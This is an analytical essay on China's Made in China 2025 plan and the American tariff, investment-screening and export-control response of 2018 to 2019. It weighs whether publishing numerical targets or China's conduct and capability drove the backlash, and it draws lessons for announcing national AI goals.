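# Made in China 2025, the Western backlash, and the cost of announcing national AI goals

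## The plan and the American response, 2015 to 2019

In May 2015, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to upgrade manufacturing in ten high-technology sectors and reduce the country's dependence on foreign components. From 2018 the United States government cited the plan to justify tariffs on Chinese goods and limits on Chinese investment, and the Chinese government soon stopped using the name in public.

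There are two main explanations of the American response. The first is that China provoked it by publishing numerical targets. The second is that the United States was reacting to what Chinese companies and agencies were doing and how capable they had become, so a quieter plan would have drawn much the same response. Which explanation is right matters to any government deciding how openly to state national goals for artificial intelligence (AI). China published its own AI goals in a separate plan in 2017.

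### What the plan contained

The PRC State Council's *Made in China 2025* (2015) described Chinese manufacturing as "large but not strong". Factories produced enormous volumes but relied on foreign suppliers for core technology and high-end equipment. The plan also described competition from rich countries trying to rebuild their industry and poorer ones taking over low-cost work. Chinese industry was less automated than its rich competitors, with 19 industrial robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2015, against 176 in the United States and 301 in Germany, according to a study also titled *Made in China 2025*, by Wübbeke, Meissner and colleagues (2016) for the Berlin think tank MERICS.

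The ten sectors were:

- information technology, including chips and telecoms equipment
- computer-controlled machine tools and robots
- aviation and space equipment
- offshore engineering equipment and advanced ships
- rail equipment
- energy-saving and new-energy vehicles (mainly electric cars)
- electrical power equipment
- farm machinery
- new materials
- biotechnology, medicines and medical devices

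AI had no sector of its own. Neural networks come up under communications equipment, next to quantum computing.

The State Council's plan had three stages. China was to join the ranks of the manufacturing powers by 2025, reach the middle of those ranks by 2035, and move to the front by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Later summaries sometimes shorten this timeline. *Made in China 2025*, from the Swedish think tank ISDP, puts global leadership at 2035, fourteen years earlier than the plan does.

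The plan's drafters borrowed from Germany's Industry 4.0 strategy and the American "Industrial Internet". The German strategy aimed to connect machines, sensors and software so that production lines could adjust themselves, and the American idea was similar but put more emphasis on software. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state advisory body, took up the German concept in a 2013 report that laid the groundwork for the plan.

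Wübbeke and colleagues thought companies led the German and American efforts on which China modelled its plan, while the Chinese government was pressing modernisation on firms that mostly preferred cheap, good-enough equipment. The German government had provided about €200 million for Industry 4.0 research, while two Chinese national funds had about €2.7 billion for advanced manufacturing and about €19 billion for chips.

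### Two documents and two kinds of target

Much of the later argument is about numbers, and the numbers do not all come from the same document.

The State Council text has a table of twelve indicators for 2020 and 2025, none of which is a market share. Manufacturers' research spending, for instance, was to rise from 0.95% of revenue in 2015 to 1.68% in 2025, and carbon dioxide emissions per unit of industrial output were to fall by 40%.

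The plan's domestic-content targets appear later, in a box about basic industrial capabilities. They call for China to secure 40% of its core components and key materials for itself by 2020, and 70% by 2025. The stated reason was to reduce others' control over supply. Wübbeke and colleagues treat the 70% as a domestic market share for Chinese suppliers. The Chinese phrase, which the translators render as "independent assurance", is looser than that, but it still offers foreign suppliers little comfort.

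The sector-by-sector figures come from a companion document, the Made in China 2025 technology roadmap, often called the Green Book after its cover. The authors were 48 academics of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and more than 400 other experts. The Japan Times (2018) described it as an unofficial document of 296 pages, and pointed out that the official plan contains no specific market-share targets for Chinese companies. The roadmap has many. BloombergQuint's *As Trump Weighs Tariffs, China’s Industrial Ambitions Loom Large* (2018) listed these domestic shares among them:

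- 95% for agricultural machinery
- 90% for new-energy vehicles
- 80% for mobile communication equipment
- 70% for industrial robots

The same list sets a target of 56% of the world market for Chinese integrated circuits. For phone chips, Wübbeke and colleagues report a goal of 40% of the Chinese market by 2025.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology maintained that the roadmap was a scientific document with no policy force. Its minister, Miao Wei, wrote in April 2018 that the plan would apply equally to local and foreign companies. But Vice-Premier Ma Kai, who chaired the plan's steering group, had endorsed the roadmap, and the State Council text orders the regular release of technology roadmaps for key areas of manufacturing. Wübbeke and colleagues suspected that ministries were passing content targets to companies through semi-official papers to avoid openly breaching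 World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The German ambassador wrote to Miao asking about such targets for electric vehicles but received no answer.

The roadmap seems to be unofficial in its legal form, but the label probably understates its weight. American accounts have tended to ignore the distinction between the roadmap and the plan. As late as June 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Made in China 2025 and China’s Industrial Policies*, a briefing for members of Congress, attributed the sector market shares to the plan itself.

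### The first objections came from Europe

The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, translated the roadmap in late 2015 and passed the translation to companies, governments and research institutes. According to the Chamber's paper *China's Next Generation Industrial Policy*, the translation was the basis for the MERICS study of December 2016, a European business report of March 2017, and the Chamber's own report later that year.

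Wübbeke and colleagues, who had interviewed more than 60 people in companies, associations and politics, objected to the state helping Chinese firms replace foreign ones, first in China and then abroad, but not to China becoming more innovative. They pointed to subsidies that foreign firms could not get and to information technology markets that were closing to them. They also described state-guided purchases of European and American technology companies, which in their view took advantage of open economies without offering the same openness in return. They recommended wider screening of investments and an inquiry into whether the localisation targets broke WTO rules. They were also fairly sceptical about the plan, which they expected to produce a small group of very strong companies but miss its goal of upgrading industry as a whole.

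The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, which represents European companies there, had more specific grievances. The European Chamber's *China Manufacturing 2025* (2017) objected to the number of domestic and international market-share targets in the planning documents, and to recurring language about self-sufficiency and "indigenous innovation". Most of the report, though, concerns policy tools:

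- New rules for electric vehicles put European carmakers under intense pressure to hand over advanced technology in exchange for access to the market.
- Subsidies were feeding overcapacity in cheaper industrial robots.
- Access to the information technology market was shrinking.

The chamber saw short-term openings for some European suppliers but expected the plan to amount largely to import substitution in the long term.

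In its press statement of 7 March 2017, the European Chamber (2017) also warned Beijing against stoking tensions with trading partners, a year before Washington announced any tariffs. The chamber represents companies that stood to lose money from Chinese practices, so its account of those practices is not neutral. In June 2018 the White House (2018) published a report on Chinese technology policy that quoted the chamber's study.

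### The Section 301 case

The United States responded using Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to investigate a foreign government's practices and impose tariffs or other restrictions. USTR can open a case on its own initiative or after a petition from industry. It then asks the foreign government for consultations and collects public comments, and it normally has a year to decide.

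If a practice violates a trade agreement, USTR generally has to act, and it is expected to use the agreement's own dispute procedure first. If the practice is "unreasonable" or discriminatory and burdens American commerce, USTR may act but does not have to. The statute defines "unreasonable" broadly enough to include unfair practices that breach no international obligation, which lets Washington impose tariffs on its own judgement.

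The China case was the first Section 301 investigation since 2013, as Mayer Brown's *Section 301 Report by U.S. Trade Representative* (2018) noted. US Trade Representative Robert Lighthizer opened it in August 2017 at President Trump's direction, according to USTR's *President Trump Announces Strong Actions to Address China's Unfair Trade* (2018). USTR's *Section 301 Fact Sheet* lists a public hearing on 10 October 2017, two rounds of written comments and about 70 submissions from companies, trade associations, academics and others.

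USTR published its findings on 22 March 2018. There were four, which USTR's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* summarises:

- **Technology transfer.** China used joint-venture requirements, limits on foreign ownership and administrative approvals to make American companies hand technology to Chinese ones.
- **Licensing.** Chinese rules prevented American companies from licensing their technology on market terms.
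- **Acquisitions.** The Chinese state directed and assisted the systematic purchase of American companies and assets in order to obtain their technology.
- **Cyber theft.** The state carried out and supported intrusions into American commercial networks to take valuable business information.

None of the four is about announcing a target, but the report cites the plan throughout to explain what the practices were for. USTR (2018) made the same link on 3 April, when it proposed a first list of tariffs. It said the transfer policies "bolster China's stated intention of seizing economic leadership in advanced technology", as set out in plans such as Made in China 2025.

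The Congressional Research Service's *Tricks of the Trade* (2018) explains that the President ordered two main responses, a WTO complaint about licensing and tariffs to address the other findings. He also told the Treasury to propose limits on Chinese investment. Government economists had estimated the harm to the United States at $50 billion a year, and USTR sized its tariff list to match, at about $50 billion of imports. The match is loose, since a 25% duty on that amount of trade comes to no more than $12.5 billion.

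### The measures of 2018 and 2019

USTR drew up the proposed list of about 1,300 tariff lines from products that it judged to benefit from China's industrial plans. In June 2018, after public comments, the agency kept 818 of those lines, covering about $34 billion of imports, and proposed 284 new ones, covering about $16 billion, which went through a separate review. China retaliated, Washington widened the tariffs, and by the end of 2019 they covered most of what the United States bought from China. Over the same period, Congress tightened the screening of foreign investment, and the Commerce Department cut off individual Chinese companies from American technology.

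| Date | Measure | Scope | Made in China 2025 in the official text |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Export ban on ZTE | Seven years; lifted in July 2018 | No |
| 6 July 2018 | First tariff list | $34 billion of imports at 25% | Yes |
| 13 August 2018 | Investment-screening law | Minority stakes in sensitive businesses | Yes, in a reporting clause |
| 23 August 2018 | Second tariff list | $16 billion at 25% | Yes, in the June announcement of both lists |
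| 24 September 2018 | Third tariff list | $200 billion at 10% | Not as a ground for the tariffs |
| 10 May 2019 | Increase on the third list | From 10% to 25% | Not as a ground |
| 16 May 2019 | Export restrictions on Huawei | Licence needed for American technology | No |
| 1 September 2019 | Fourth tariff list, first part | About $120 billion at 15% | Not as a ground |

The plan played its largest part in the first tariffs. In June 2018 USTR said that its first two lists focused on sectors that contribute to the plan or benefit from it. It justified the $200 billion list on the grounds that China had retaliated and had not changed the practices described in the March report. It attributed the higher rate in May 2019 to Chinese negotiators going back on earlier commitments. Tariffs on the second part of the fourth list, which covered about $160 billion of goods, were due on 15 December 2019,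 but Washington suspended them when the two governments reached a partial trade deal.

The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, which Trump signed as part of the annual defence bill, widened the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies that reviews deals for security risks. Before the act, the committee could review deals that gave a foreigner control of an American business. It can now also review smaller stakes in companies that hold critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These powers apply to investors from any country, but the act also requires the Commerce Department to report every two years on Chinese investment in the United States, including how far its pattern fits the objectives of Made in China 2025.

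The cases against companies had other grounds. ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, had admitted in 2017 to illegally shipping American technology to Iran. The Commerce Department imposed the ban in April 2018 because ZTE had made false statements about disciplining the staff involved. The company depended so heavily on American chips that it halted its main operations within weeks. It regained access after agreeing to pay a $1 billion penalty, place another $400 million in escrow and replace its leadership.

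The Commerce Department put Huawei, a much larger telecoms company, on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. It cited national security and an indictment over alleged violations of sanctions on Iran.

The case of Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed memory-chip maker, is more closely related to the plan. The department added the company to the same list in October 2018, reasoning that its new production, probably using American technology, threatened the survival of American firms that supply chips for military systems. This objection concerned a Chinese company's capacity in one of the plan's sectors and did not depend on any published target. Controls on a whole class of advanced chips came only in October 2022.

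Beijing began removing the name Made in China 2025 from official media and documents in mid-2018, but Zenglein and Holzmann found in *Evolving Made in China 2025* (2019) that the plan's aims had not changed.

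## The case that the published targets provoked the countermeasures

Beijing dropped the name and kept the policies, which suggests that at least some Chinese officials thought the publicity itself had done damage. On this view, announcing the goals harmed China because rivals acted on the announcement, in addition to any reaction to what the government actually did.

A published target can bring on a response in three ways:

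- It reveals intent, so foreign governments no longer have to guess what a subsidy or a takeover is for.
- It gives scattered complaints one name.
- It hands the rival a list of sectors to hit.

A plan's slogan and its details can contribute to countermeasures separately. A famous slogan could unite complaints even if it contained no numbers, and foreign governments could take their list of sectors from an obscure technical annex.

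### Stated intent

Many industrial policies are ambiguous on their own. A Chinese fund that buys an American chip company may just want a good investment. Once the Chinese state has published a goal of 70% self-sufficiency in core components, the same purchase looks like a step towards replacing foreign suppliers, who can then complain before they have lost any sales.

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued along these lines to a House committee in July 2018. According to ITIF (2018), he cited the plan as grounds for expecting significant American job losses within two decades in industries from semiconductors to cars, because Chinese policies were "unabashedly targeting" market share in them. Most of this harm had not yet happened.

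When the White House presented the Section 301 findings in March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that the recent steel and aluminium tariffs dealt more or less with the present, while "this action on intellectual property rights deals with the future". The economists Ju, Ma and colleagues quote the remark in their conference slides, *Trade Wars and Industrial Policy along the Global Value Chains* (2021).

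Official American statements relied on the fact that China had announced its aims. In April 2018, USTR cited China's "stated intention" of seizing economic leadership. In June, USTR's *Section 301 Product List Fact Sheet* described the aim as "seizing economic dominance of certain advanced technology sectors". "Dominance" was an American interpretation of a plan that did not expect China to lead until 2049, though the roadmap's world-market target for chips gave it some support.

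At a press conference on 7 November 2018, President Trump said he had found "China 25" "very insulting" because it meant that China would take over the world economically in 2025 (Asia Times, 2018). He said he had told the Chinese so and they had got rid of it. Trump was claiming a victory, so the remark is not a careful account of his motives. But if it is roughly honest, the plan's title provoked him more than its targets did. He took the year in the title as a deadline for overtaking the United States, but the plan set no such deadline.

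### One name for many complaints

The four Section 301 findings concern separate practices that hurt different companies in different ways, and Made in China 2025 offered a purpose that could connect them.

The report mentions Made in China 2025 a total of 116 times, according to Ding and Dafoe's *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), a study of how governments decide which technologies matter to national security. They cite an article by Lorand Laskai of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Ding and Dafoe write that while most attention was on steel and soybeans, astute observers noticed that the report singled out this plan.

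The label was also useful to people who did not work on chip policy. In February 2019 the US Senate Committee on Small Business and Entrepreneurship held a hearing called "Made in China 2025 and the Future of American Industry". By then Chinese state media had been avoiding the name for more than half a year.

It is less clear how much the plan influenced the officials who ran the case. A June 2018 Reuters report published by Free Malaysia Today, *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens ‘Made in China 2025’ message*, says it provoked the more hawkish members of Trump's team, including Lighthizer and the trade adviser Peter Navarro. But Lighthizer's own testimony is mostly about China's conduct. On the day the Section 301 report came out, he told the Senate Finance Committee what "keeps me awake at night", which the Canadian news site rdnewsnow reported was technology transfer as a condition of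 doing business with Beijing. The plan may have shown him why that conduct mattered without being what first alarmed him.

### A list of sectors to hit

The effect of publication is easiest to trace in the first tariff list. A government that wants to tax $50 billion of imports has to choose among thousands of product codes and defend its choice. USTR explained how it had chosen in the Federal Register (2018), the US government's official journal:

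1. Trade analysts from several agencies identified products that benefit from Chinese industrial policies, "including Made in China 2025".
2. They removed products whose taxation was likely to disrupt the American economy, along with tariff lines subject to legal or administrative constraints.
3. They ranked the remaining products by the likely effect on American consumers, using trade data on whether other countries could supply the same goods.
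4. They filled the list from the products with the lowest consumer impact, up to about $50 billion of annual trade.

Candidate products were therefore selected based on China's plans, then narrowed based on American costs. Made in China 2025 was not the only plan used in the first step, but it is the only one the notice names.

On 29 May 2018 Trump tied the final list more closely to Made in China 2025 by announcing a 25% tariff on goods "containing industrially significant technology", including those related to the plan. By then USTR had received about 3,200 written comments and heard 121 witnesses over three days. According to USTR's *Notice of Action and Request for Public Comment* (2018), officials then reviewed the tariff lines again to check how far they covered such technology.

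| Stage | Tariff lines | Annual imports |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed in April 2018 | 1,333 | about $50 billion |
| Removed in June | 515 | about $14 billion |
| Kept, taxed from 6 July | 818 | about $34 billion |
| New lines put forward in June | 284 | about $16 billion |
| Kept and new lines together | 1,102 | about $50 billion |

The value of the removed lines is an estimate from *Televisions Off, Chips Thrown In*, an analysis by the trade-data firm Panjiva, so the column does not add up exactly. Flat-panel televisions, at $4 billion, were the largest item removed. Plastics made up 52% of the new lines. New materials are one of the plan's ten sectors, but the large share of plastics suggests that officials were reading the plan broadly.

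Many companies told USTR that a particular product came only from China, that a tariff on it would do severe harm, and that the product had nothing to do with Made in China 2025. USTR responded by creating a process for excluding individual products from the tariffs.

The administration considered using a similar category to restrict investment. According to Free Malaysia Today, in June 2018 it was weighing a rule to stop companies with at least 25% Chinese ownership from buying American firms with "industrially significant technology". The investment law that Congress passed that August instead applied to buyers from every country.

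### Whether the tariffs fell on the plan's sectors

Official descriptions of a tariff list could be window dressing, so it helps that economists have checked where the tariffs landed. Ju, Ma and colleagues, in *Trade wars and industrial policy competitions*, matched the plan's strategic industries to four-digit customs codes, which are broad product groups. They then averaged the tariffs of July and August 2018 across the groups. The average was 12.07% on products associated with the plan and 1.71% on other manufactured products, a ratio of about seven to one. (Both are below 25% because USTR taxed only some of the narrower lines within each group.)

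They also tested other explanations. In the appendix to a 2023 working-paper version, they compare the first tariffs with the size of American imports from China, two measures of China's export strength, and American industries' exposure to Chinese competition since 2000. None of these measures correlates with the tariffs. The two largest American imports from China in 2017 were mobile phones, at $72 billion, and computers, at $50 billion. The first tariffs averaged zero on phones and 0.74% on computers. The heaviest duties fell on machinery and equipment that Americans rarely bought from China. A government trying to shrink its trade deficit or win back lost factory jobs would probably have chosen other goods.

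This is good evidence that the countermeasures targeted the plan's sectors, but weaker evidence that they did so because China published the plan.

The 12.07% and 1.71% are simple averages that do not control for other features of the products. USTR had said that it started from products that benefit from the plan, so its method would produce a large gap almost automatically.

The consumer ranking also explains some of the pattern. Officials preferred to put tariffs on goods that Americans could buy from other countries, and China tends not to be the main supplier of those goods yet. This mattered enough that phones escaped the first tariffs even though the roadmap set an 80% domestic target for mobile communication equipment.

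The sectors in Made in China 2025 may also have been attractive targets for tariffs even if China had not announced the plan. In Ju and colleagues' economic model, these industries have stronger economies of scale than others, so their costs fall more as production grows. Chinese subsidies shrink the American producers, which gives Washington more reason to protect them. Assuming no retaliation, the first tariffs raise US welfare by 0.033% if China subsidises the sectors and by 0.027% if it does not. Both gains are tiny, but the motive for tariffs in the model depends on subsidies and scale, and the model has no variable for whether China announced anything.

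To keep its industrial goals quiet, China would also have had to withhold more than one document. Ju and colleagues note that the 13th Five-Year Plan, published in 2016, included guidelines for carrying out Made in China 2025 and supporting emerging strategic industries. American analysts could have used that plan instead, though its list would have been less convenient.

### Chinese critics of the publicity

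In the summer of 2018 several people in China said publicly that the country had been boasting too much about its technology. The best known was Liu Yadong, editor-in-chief of *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. In a speech on 21 June he argued that exaggerating Chinese progress fed foreign gossip about a "China threat" and harmed the country, according to The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor*. Hu Xijin, editor of the nationalist tabloid *Global Times*, approved of the speech in a column under a pseudonym. His newspaper said in an editorial the same month that China had become "overconfident" about its technology.

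Zhong Wei, a professor at Beijing Normal University, seems to have favoured similar restraint. The industry ministry had described the plan's "significant and symbolic achievements", but at a half-yearly briefing six months later it made only muted references to the plan. Mai wrote in *Beijing continues to play down 'Made in China 2025'* that this tone was very much in keeping with Zhong's recent suggestions.

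The most direct statement about the plan itself is second-hand. An unnamed senior Western diplomat told Reuters that some Chinese officials, also unnamed, had said that pushing the plan so forcefully and publicly was a mistake because it had increased pressure on China.

These critics support the general idea that loud ambition has drawbacks, but most of them were not talking about targets. Liu's main example, according to Chemistry World's *Policy change looks to move away from scientific hype*, was the state news agency's claim that China had produced four "great inventions" of the modern age: high-speed rail, electronic payments, bike sharing and online shopping. None of them originated in China. He said people who hyped such achievements had "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves". He was objecting to overstating what China could already do. A country can publish a target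 without doing that, and if the target is to catch up, the country is admitting that it is behind.

The timing also suggests that something other than the plan changed the mood. The China Project traces the change to the American ban on ZTE in April, which showed how much Chinese companies depended on American chips. Three days after the ban, Liu's newspaper began a series on technologies in which China lagged.

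The critics were not clearly independent of the government either. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research programme on Chinese media, told Chemistry World that Liu was reflecting a change already under way in the propaganda system. Frithjof Arp, a business professor at Nottingham University's campus in Zhejiang, thought the speech was most likely part of an official effort to distract from China's continued success in extracting knowledge from abroad.

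### A reason or a justification

The main weakness of this case is that a government may cite a text to justify something it has already decided to do. The plan had been public for more than two years when USTR opened its investigation in August 2017. In the Federal Register, USTR asked for comments on four kinds of Chinese practice. Only the item on acquisitions mentions Chinese industrial plans, and it does not name any. The 116 mentions came seven months later, in a report in which USTR had to show that Chinese practices were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. A rival's published aims are useful for making that argument, whatever the original motive for the investigation.

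American leaders also gave other motives. *Testimony of Ambassador Robert E. Lighthizer* (Lighthizer, 2018), written for a House committee the day before the report came out, addresses the trade deficit first. According to the slides by Ju and colleagues, Trump and Vice President Pence talked about deficits and jobs at the White House the next day, while Lighthizer and Ross talked about technology and intellectual property.

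The first tariff list fits Lighthizer's and Ross's concerns much better than Trump's, so the plan probably influenced which goods the United States taxed first. It is harder to tell from the American documents whether the plan had much to do with Trump's decision to impose tariffs at all, because USTR had good reason to cite it either way.

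## The case that conduct and capability mattered more than words

The other explanation is that Washington was reacting to Chinese conduct and capability. On this view the plan was mainly a convenient text to quote.

Much of the record fits the view that conduct and capability mattered more than words. All four Section 301 findings describe practices, and the American cases against ZTE, Huawei and Fujian Jinhua did not depend on any announced goal. Some of the capability that worried foreign governments also predates the plan. Chinese shipyards received about $91 billion in subsidies between 2006 and 2013, and China was the largest shipbuilding country by 2015. Both facts come from *Made in China 2025: Evaluating China's Performance* (Blaugher and Gordon, 2025), a staff report for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

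Midea, a Chinese appliance company, acquired the robot maker Kuka in January 2017, and the deal seems to have changed more minds in Germany than the plan did. Jost Wübbeke, who led the 2016 MERICS study, told The Wire China (2025) that it was a turning point in how Germany saw China, and that blocking Chinese investment became much easier afterwards. But his study had already connected such purchases to the plan, which gave Germans a reason to see the deal as more than an ordinary takeover.

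If conduct mattered most, the American response should have followed Chinese actions rather than the plan's publication, and dropping the plan's name should have made little difference as long as the policies continued.

### Three years of publicity

Eliot Chen tested the timing in *“Made in China 2025” Unmade?* while a summer associate at MacroPolo, a Chicago think tank on the Chinese economy. Chen collected 2,975 articles that mentioned the plan, from its first appearance in June 2014 to 1 July 2019. Of these, 2,542 came from Xinhua, the state news agency, and *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The other 433 came from five American outlets, including the *New York Times* and Politico.

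The two Chinese outlets published over 1,400 articles on the plan from 2015 to 2017, and their coverage peaked in the last quarter of 2015 at more than four articles a day. The five American outlets published 17 articles on it in total from 2014 to 2017. Their coverage peaked in the second quarter of 2018, ten quarters after the Chinese peak and just after the Section 301 report.

China promoted the plan loudly for almost three years, and the American press barely noticed. Specialists who did notice often discounted it. David Lin, then a diplomat at the American consulate in Shanghai, told The Wire China that a colleague disregarded the plan because it contained no investment opportunities for Americans. He said China put out very ambitious industrial plans all the time.

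This is a problem for any simple claim that announcing a goal provokes rivals. It also makes press alarm an unlikely cause of the Section 301 case. When USTR opened its investigation in August 2017, the five outlets had published at most 17 articles on the plan between them. Coverage surged after the government's report, and Chen thinks the report probably caused the surge.

The delay in American press coverage does not rule out the plan's targets as a cause of the backlash. Officials and lobbyists do not depend on newspapers, and the US Chamber of Commerce had translated the roadmap by late 2015. Chen found that American coverage picked up in early 2017, shortly after the MERICS study came out and around the time a new administration with a different China policy took office. The targets may have provoked a backlash only once they had been translated and a president wanted to use them.

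Chen's method also has limits:

- The study measures media coverage, which is only a rough guide to what governments knew or cared about. Chen does not claim to have shown causation.
- Chen kept both copies when Xinhua and *People's Daily* ran the same article, but deleted duplicates within each American outlet.
- To measure the tone of American articles, Chen added up scores for individual words, a method that misses negation and irony. Overall tone stayed positive even after the Section 301 report, perhaps because the software scored whole articles that mentioned the plan only in passing.
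- The Chinese totals are hard to reconcile. Taking away the 1,400 articles from 2015 to 2017 and the roughly 40 from the year after May 2018 seems to leave around 1,000, mostly for the first months of 2018. That would be a higher rate than at the reported peak.

The ten-quarter lag is large enough to survive most of these problems.

A similar episode began in 2006, when the State Council published a 15-year science and technology plan that promoted "indigenous innovation" and aimed to cut dependence on foreign technology to below 30% by 2020. Foreign business groups complained most loudly only from late 2009, more than three years later, when Chinese ministries threatened foreign sales by drawing up a government procurement catalogue that favoured products with Chinese-owned intellectual property. In January 2011 President Hu Jintao promised in Washington to separate innovation policy from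 government purchasing. The United States did not respond with broad tariffs.

### How Beijing dropped the name

Chen dates the end of regular coverage to 17 May 2018, about two weeks after a round of trade talks ended without a deal. President Trump announced relief for ZTE the same week. Chen suggests the two may have been connected but has no direct evidence.

The cut-off may have been less sudden than that date suggests. *Facing U.S. blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message* (Martina, Yao and Chen, Reuters, 2018) reported more than 140 mentions of the plan in Xinhua's Chinese-language items in the first five months of 2018, and none after 5 June. Three journalists at state media told Reuters that they were under orders to avoid the name, while two others had received no such orders. China Digital Times, a site that tracks censorship, published a leaked directive from June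 that repeated the ban.

The ban did not cover the whole government. *As Trade Fight Looms, China Turns Censors on Its Own Policies*, a June 2018 *New York Times* report carried by WRAL, noted that a high-level agency had just posted a speech mentioning the plan and that local government websites still referred to it. Official media ran about 40 articles mentioning the plan over the following year. Chen noticed that five were about relations with Europe, where Beijing may have thought the name less sensitive.

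Higher-level documents began to leave out the name Made in China 2025. In July 2018, *China Sticks to High-Tech Overhaul, Despite Drawing U.S. Ire* (Ke, 2018) described a meeting between the State Council and the agency that supervises state-owned companies. The meeting's agenda still steered state capital towards electric vehicles, satellites and the industrial internet, but the published account did not mention the plan. In December, State Council guidance to local governments dropped the name too.

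President Xi Jinping had already shown that the policy depended little on its title. In a speech on innovation on 28 May, he said that core technology "cannot be demanded, bought or begged". Chen found that official media used the term "core technology" somewhat more often after the cut-off, and "indigenous innovation" about as often as before.

Beijing's advisers also kept publishing detailed targets while the government played down the slogan. Blaugher and Gordon note that updated versions of the technology roadmap came out in 2017, 2019 and 2023, with revised targets and additional sectors.

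### Whether silence helped

Washington asked Beijing to end subsidies rather than to stop publicising the plan. In early April 2018, according to Davies (2018), Vice-Premier Liu He told officials that Beijing had rejected an American request to stop subsidising industries related to the plan. The Americans tried again in May. Their demands included an immediate end to subsidies that fed excess capacity in the plan's industries and a $200 billion cut in the trade deficit by the end of 2020, according to BloombergQuint's *Here's What the U.S., China Demanded of Each Other on Trade*. Chinese officials said they would accept no limits on the programme, as Bradsher (2018) reported in *U.S.-China trade talks end with strong demands*.

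Beijing therefore gave up the publicity, which nobody had asked it to do, and kept the subsidies. Chen calls this a "concession in perception".

The countermeasures continued. All the Section 301 tariffs of 2018 and 2019 took effect after the cut-off, and the chip controls followed in October 2022. American critics also kept recognising the policy under other names. In *China's new industrial policy dismissed as 'Made in China 2025' rehash*, Wang and Behsudi report that a later plan to combine smart manufacturing with the internet and create national champions by 2025 looked to many hardliners in Washington like a copy of the old one.

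This fits the view that conduct mattered more than words, but it is a weak test of that view. American officials already knew the targets. The policies continued, so anyone who had objected to them still had reason to object. By then, each side was also retaliating against the other's tariffs, which helped keep the dispute going.

The episode suggests that withdrawing a name achieves little once rivals have noticed it. It cannot show what would have happened if China had never published the targets. A better comparison would be a country with similar subsidies and acquisitions but no public plan, or a China that kept the slogan and ended the subsidies.

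### What open targets do at home

Announcing goals publicly may be worth some foreign hostility if it helps a government achieve them. China's central government relies on thousands of local officials, banks and companies to carry out its industrial policy. From a public list of favoured sectors, officials can learn which projects Beijing is likely to reward, and banks can learn which borrowers have political backing.

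In 2024, the governor of Anhui, a largely rural province, listed his priorities to Craig Allen, then president of the US-China Business Council, and they closely matched the plan's sectors, according to The Wire China. Wübbeke thinks that the plan succeeded partly because of its clear name and marketing, and that no later slogan has been as powerful. But the governor was speaking six years after state media stopped using the name, so publicity may matter less once officials have learned the priorities.

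The same signal also attracts people who want the money. In 2017 the city of Huzhou gave the milk-tea maker Xiangpiaopiao 16.56 million yuan (about $2.5 million), roughly a tenth of the city's Made in China 2025 funds, for a "smart" factory. The South China Morning Post's *Is Beijing going back to the future* (2018) uses the case to show how local governments distort national policy. Beijing had earmarked 51.61 billion yuan for local versions of the plan that year. A government advisory committee found that most of these were existing regional plans under a new label, and warned that the overlap could cause another round of overcapacity.

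Relabelling probably made the plan look bigger and better organised from abroad than it was. Bradsher described it as a $300 billion programme. Zhong Wei, the Beijing professor, said the central government had made no arrangements for the plan's staff, budget or resources. To the extent that Washington was reacting to an exaggerated picture, the publicity itself did harm.

China probably could not have had the plan's benefits without the foreign attention. It could have sent the targets to officials privately, but a document that has to reach every province and thousands of companies is unlikely to stay secret for long. Even the order not to mention the plan leaked within weeks.

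### The results by 2025

Blaugher and Gordon compared China's performance with the 2015 roadmap, which had more than 250 targets. They looked at global market share, domestic sourcing and the development of particular technologies. China broadly met its goals in about half the sectors: electric vehicles, electrical equipment, medicines and medical devices, ships, and space equipment.

It missed many of the domestic market-share goals elsewhere, sometimes by a lot:

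| Product | Goal for Chinese suppliers' share of the home market | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50% by 2020 | 16.6% in 2020 |
| Computer-controlled machine tools | 80% by 2025 | About 33% |
| Industrial robots | 70% by 2025 | 52% in early to late 2024 |
| Large passenger aircraft | 10% by 2025 | 7% in 2024 |
| Farm machinery | 95% by 2025 | 90% in 2023 |

Blaugher and Gordon treat the chip figure as a goal, but it was a projection in the roadmap. An industry could miss its target and still grow rapidly. Chinese robot makers, for example, almost tripled their share of their home market from only 18% in 2015.

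Other scorecards differ because they measure different things. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (2025), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, rates China strong on all of the report's measures in only two sectors, rail and electrical power equipment. Blaugher and Gordon consider China a world leader in rail but don't count the sector as a success because China missed its export goals.

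None of these scorecards measures how much the published targets contributed. Blaugher and Gordon say that China was already on course to dominate ships and electrical equipment before 2015. Electric vehicles are the plan's clearest success, but according to The Wire China, the planners failed to foresee how quickly battery cars would overtake petrol ones, and many of their targets concerned fuel consumption. Subsidies, protected markets and consumer incentives probably did more than the targets.

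The plan fell short mostly in industries where a few foreign companies held technology that was hard to copy, such as jet engines and advanced chips. Blaugher and Gordon think foreign export controls probably delayed China's advanced chip industry further. If the plan's publicity helped bring on those controls, it harmed China most in advanced chips.

### Pressure and self-reliance

Foreign pressure also changed China's goals. Mischer (2025), in *Made in China 2025 – successful enough to make an industrial-policy sequel credible*, a commentary for MERICS, argues that the plan's first purpose was to keep growth from stalling before China became rich. Self-reliance was also one of its goals, but became the main one only after the American restrictions on ZTE and Huawei. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, sees a similar shift in the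 five-year plan that began in 2021. He told The Wire China that the five-year plan discussed industrial policy in the context of foreign limits on technology, which Made in China 2025 had not done.

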